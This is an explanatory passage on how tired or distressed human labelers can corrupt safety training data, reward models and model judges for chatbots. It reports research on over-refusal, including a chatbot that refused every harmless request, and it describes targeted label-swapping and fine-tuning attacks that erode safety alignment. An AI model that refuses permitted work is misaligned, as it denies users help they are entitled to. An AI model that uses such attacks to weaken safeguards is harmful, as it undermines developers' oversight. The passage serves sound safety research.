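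With this approach, each human label matters much more than it did among 100,000 others. Suppose a developer uses a small human-checked set to choose a threshold at which the classifier catches 90% of harmful items. The set contains 100 harmful items, but the checkers missed the 20 subtlest. The classifier catches 72 of the 80 they found, which is the intended 90%. If it catches only half of the 20 they missed, its true rate is 82%, and the developer cannot see the difference.

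Such a set is small enough to label carefully, though, so the developer can have several people label every item, each at a different time of day.

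## How labeling errors reach refusal training

A safety classifier is trained on one label per item, but a chatbot also has to learn what to say. Its developers therefore collect several judgments about each request, and a tired or distressed labeler can get any of them wrong. For example, a user might type, "Write a text that will scare my ex into answering me." Under the developer's policy, the chatbot should decline to write a threat and may offer to help with a calm message.

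### From request to reply

Before a developer uses a request in refusal training, someone has to decide whether it is harmful. A labeler who has read threats all week may find a request to write one mild and mark it harmless. The developer then pairs it with a helpful answer, and the model learns to write the threat. A labeler whom the work has made suspicious could make the opposite mistake with a novelist's request for a scene in which a man threatens his ex. The developer would pair that request with a refusal, which teaches the model to over-refuse.

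According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), if about 5% of the training examples pair a toxic request with a refusal, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic requests. In a set of 20,000 examples, that 5% is 1,000 refusals, so mislabeling 100 of the toxic requests as harmless would remove a tenth of the refusals.

Mistakes on harmless requests matter most when the request looks harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to cues that harmless requests share with the harmful ones in training. In its experiments, 248 harmless examples built around those cues gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness than about 22,000 ordinary harmless ones. The novelist's request is harmless but contains such cues. If a labeler marks it harmful, the training data gains a refusal and loses an example that would have taught the model to distinguish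 harmless requests from harmful ones.

Labels at this step are often disputed. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators judged prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard classifier, and disagreed with 27.5% of the original labels. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Software produced the original labels, so the disagreement isn't evidence of fatigue. But the annotators found harm that the software had missed in prompts written to disguise their purpose, and a person who skims would probably miss it too.

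Next, someone supplies the reply that the model should imitate. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's labelers sampled four replies to each request from a model, rated each from 1 to 7, and either copied an ideal reply or wrote one. Copying is quicker, so a tired labeler might copy a curt or preachy refusal instead of writing a better one. Labelers' habits do reach the data. In one experiment, some labelers handling self-harm requests favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

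Developers also turn the ratings into comparisons that mark one reply as better than another. They use these to train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's replies during training. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

One of the four replies to the user who wants to scare an ex might be a page of detailed threats. A labeler who can't bear to read it may skim it and guess its rank. OpenAI also let its labelers resample individual replies to get a wider range of quality, and a distressed labeler could use that option to swap a horrible reply for a milder one. The worst replies would then rarely appear in the comparisons.

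*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives a reason to worry about uninformative comparisons. It lists unsafe requests that models refused in both of their initial responses but complied with after DPO. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found a similar problem in the text a model first learns language from. Keeping only the safest text raised the success rate of attacks on the model from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding text that handled difficult topics responsibly, along with explicit refusals and other changes, cut it to 20.0%.

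Even a careful comparison shows only which reply is better, not whether either is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to check two public datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred replies were unsafe, because labelers had picked the safer of two replies even when both were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected replies were safe, because labelers could reject a reply for being less helpful, so some refusals lost to compliance. Most of these labels were correct answers to the question labelers were asked. But choosing the less harmful of two harmful replies requires a fine judgment of severity, which numbness and looking away are most likely to impair.

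Finally, people or software score the finished model. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had three to five reviewers judge each comparison between OpenAI models, using 2,000 real requests related to illicit behavior. Reviewers rated each reply's safety from 0 to 3 without seeing OpenAI's policy, and scores of 2 and 3 counted as safe. If reviewers had come to see "borderline unsafe" replies as "borderline safe", every model would have looked safer. The measured difference between two models would have changed less, because the same reviewers judged both without knowing which was which.

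### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers have also corrupted a known share of the labels or comparisons used to train chatbots. Because none of these experiments involved tired or upset labelers, they can show how labeling errors would affect a model but not whether distress causes those errors.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons after swapping the better and worse reply in some of them. They chose which comparisons to swap either at random or by using a reward model's internal activity to find the ones that most strongly reinforced safety. The table shows how models with one billion and three billion parameters scored on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

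| Comparisons swapped | 1B, random | 1B, targeted | 3B, random | 3B, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 93.9 | 82.2 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 75.1 |

Random swaps had little effect, as the label-noise formula for classifiers would suggest. Targeted swaps of 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 510, lowered the smaller model's score by nine points. But its score for ordinary chat stayed about the same, so a developer who tested only everyday conversation would not have noticed the drop.

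Labelers' errors probably fall somewhere between random and targeted. Lapses are close to random, but avoidance is more targeted because people look away from the most disturbing replies. Someone who chooses blindly between two replies is wrong half the time, so a team that looked away from the most important 1% of comparisons would swap the labels on 0.5% of all comparisons. However, many of those important comparisons probably set a refusal against an explicit answer, and a labeler can recognize a refusal from its first few words. Comparisons between two harmful replies are most at risk, and this experiment doesn't show how much those matter.

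Shi and colleagues also removed comparisons that seemed to teach the model the wrong behavior. Dropping the worst 4% raised the safety scores to 94.2 and 96.5, so the original data probably contained some bad labels, whatever their cause.

Random errors seriously harm performance at much higher rates. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points when fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when more than 40% were wrong. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.6% to 55.2%.

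Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, did the same with safety data. They flipped 10%, 20% and 40% of the comparisons used to train Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B, then tested the models on clean data. Models trained with standard DPO got markedly worse as the share of flipped comparisons rose. The method that held up best used scores from a separate reward model, which had learned from unflipped labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, the same family of data. The experiment therefore shows that clean human labels can make up for corrupted ones, which doesn't help a developer whose labelers were all tired.

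Examples of wrongful compliance can do far more damage when they come after safety training. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied an attack on services that let customers train a model further on their own data. They trained Llama3-8B on 1,000 customer examples. Most were math problems, and some paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows the model's harmful score, where lower is safer.

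| Harmful share of customer examples | After 1,000 safety examples | After 10,000 safety examples | Mixed with 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 48.1 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 78.2 | 57.3 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 79.8 | 71.3 | 15.7 |

A developer who updates a chatbot with new labels each month could run into the same problem if a batch contains mislabeled harmful requests and few correct refusals. Mixing in older safety examples would be an easy precaution. An attacker's examples are probably more harmful than the ones a numbed labeler would let through.

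These experiments provide little evidence about over-refusal. The clearest case is an accident that Mu and colleagues describe. They trained a chatbot with the help of human ratings, and it refused every harmless request in their test. Only a third of the harmless requests in the data came with a low-rated refusal, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety data was only 1% of that training set.

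This could happen without any individual rating being wrong, because the instructions had not told labelers how often to include a bad refusal. A tired labeler who stopped including them would create the same imbalance. The researchers added low-rated refusals by hand and trained a second model, which answered 84.7% of harmless requests, compared with 98.1% for a model trained without safety data.

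### Written rules and model graders

Developers now leave much of this judging to models. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares replies using written principles, such as preferring the less harmful reply. Mu and colleagues thought such general principles left the model too much discretion, so they broke a detailed policy into yes/no statements, such as whether a reply contains an apology or sounds judgmental. A model grades each statement, and the grades go directly into the chatbot's reward.

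OpenAI has also trained models to reason over the policy itself. In the method that Yuan and colleagues used for GPT-5, a model reads a request along with the written policy, reasons about it and answers. Another model discards the unsafe answers, and the chatbot learns from the rest. In the next stage, graders score each reply from 0 to 1 on two measures, and the chatbot's reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

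This method depends more on judging how harmful a reply is than on deciding whether a request is harmful. Suppose the threatening text to the ex scores 0.9 for helpfulness, while an offer to write a calm message scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The threat gets the higher reward only if its safety score is above 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. A strict grader would give it a safety score near zero. If developers had tuned the grader to match people who now find such messages mild, the grader might give the threat 0.7, and training would favor it.

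People still supply a few labels to set up and check these systems. Mu and colleagues labeled 518 replies and adjusted the grader's instructions until its answers matched theirs well. By comparison, the human-rated data for the model that over-refused contained about 23,000 ratings. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, had 18 annotators check 3,000 replies, a 5% sample of those that GPT-4o had judged. They agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of 0.64.

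This change may let fewer human errors into the training data. A developer can label 518 replies as carefully as the small sets used to tune a classifier, which would be impractical with 23,000. Mu and colleagues' rule-based model answered 97.0% of harmless requests, compared with 84.7% for the model trained on human ratings, but it gave unsafe replies 2.7% of the time, while the other model gave none. The improvement on harmless requests may have come from the precise rules, and nothing links it to less tired labelers.

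The other reading is that each remaining error matters more. Thirteen wrong ratings among 23,000 would have little effect, but only 132 of the 518 replies were to requests that call for a flat refusal. If a numbed labeler got 13 of those wrong in the same direction, about a tenth of the labels used to tune the grader on such requests would be wrong, and the grader would repeat the mistake throughout training.

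The first reading is more convincing for lapses, since a small set is easy to check. But the second is more worrying for numbness, because the people a company trusts to write its reference labels may have read the most disturbing material. If they have all become lenient, they won't notice it by checking one another's work.

### Do model judges inherit human errors?

Models that judge safety pick up patterns in their training labels. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in the WildGuardMix data were labeled "unharmful". These labels are reasonable, but they encourage a model to treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety. On a measure of how easily such wording sways a judge, the most susceptible model scored 37.7%, compared with 0.7% for control wording.

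A gradual drift toward leniency should pass from labels to judges in a similar way, but there appears to be no direct test. Researchers could train one judge on labels people made while rested and another on labels the same people made at the end of a shift, then compare the two.

Model judges also make mistakes. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that a model judge disagreed with human labels on 112 of 900 new texts. It called 58 non-hateful texts hateful and missed 19 hateful ones. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that superficial features of a reply can influence model judges of safety. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one widely used judge found Llama-3-8B's replies unsafe on 87.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, while another found them unsafe on 23.5%, a gap large enough to hide any effect of labeler fatigue.

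To correct a judge's errors, developers can compare it with human labels on a small calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose a correction of this kind. The standard formula is

harmful share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The judge then flags 13.5% of all replies, and the formula gives (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10%, the true rate.

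Now suppose that the people who labeled the calibration set missed 30% of the harmful replies, independently of the judge. Measured against their labels, the judge still appears to catch 90% of harmful replies, but its false-flag rate appears to be 7.7%, because some of its correct flags now count as mistakes. The formula gives (13.5 − 7.7) / (90 − 7.7), or about 7%. The uncorrected score overstated the harm by 3.5 points. The corrected score understates it by about 3 because the labelers missed harmful replies, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

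According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), developers can correct for the labelers' errors if they know the error rates and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labelers'. They would need gold items to measure those rates, and the correction would fail if the judge and the labelers tended to miss the same coded threats. The calibration method in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) also inherits the limitations of the human preferences it is based on.

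Random errors by a judge matter less for ranking models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped a judge's labels at random in 1,000 simulations, and the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias, such as a lenient team would introduce.

Some researchers use models to correct human labels. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human comparisons in HH-RLHF, then flipped the 25% of labels that conflicted with the model's predictions. A chatbot trained on the flipped labels improved more than one trained on the originals. The paper attributes human errors partly to labelers' heavy workload. But its experiments treated the flipped labels as correct, which may have biased the results in their favor. A reward model trained on labels from a team that had become lenient would also tend to reproduce the team's leniency.

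### Who still reads the worst material

Researchers have tried to automate red-teaming, but according to Pendse and colleagues, it still depends largely on people, who have to read the output they provoke. AI companies use their own security teams and outside experts, and offer bounties to the public.

Audits also involve a lot of reading. Yuan and colleagues' reviewers compared two pairs of models, reading two replies to each request in each comparison. If both comparisons covered all 2,000 requests, that makes 8,000 replies, and with three to five reviewers per reply, 24,000 to 40,000 readings. That is at least as many as the ratings Mu and colleagues' labelers gave for training. Most of the replies were safe, and text about crime is less gruesome than video, but human reading is still common despite automatic graders.

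The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch drift among annotators. Auditors can drift as well, and hidden repeats would help catch that too. If auditors rate replies from an earlier audit as safer than they did before, part of the new model's apparent improvement comes from the change in their ratings.
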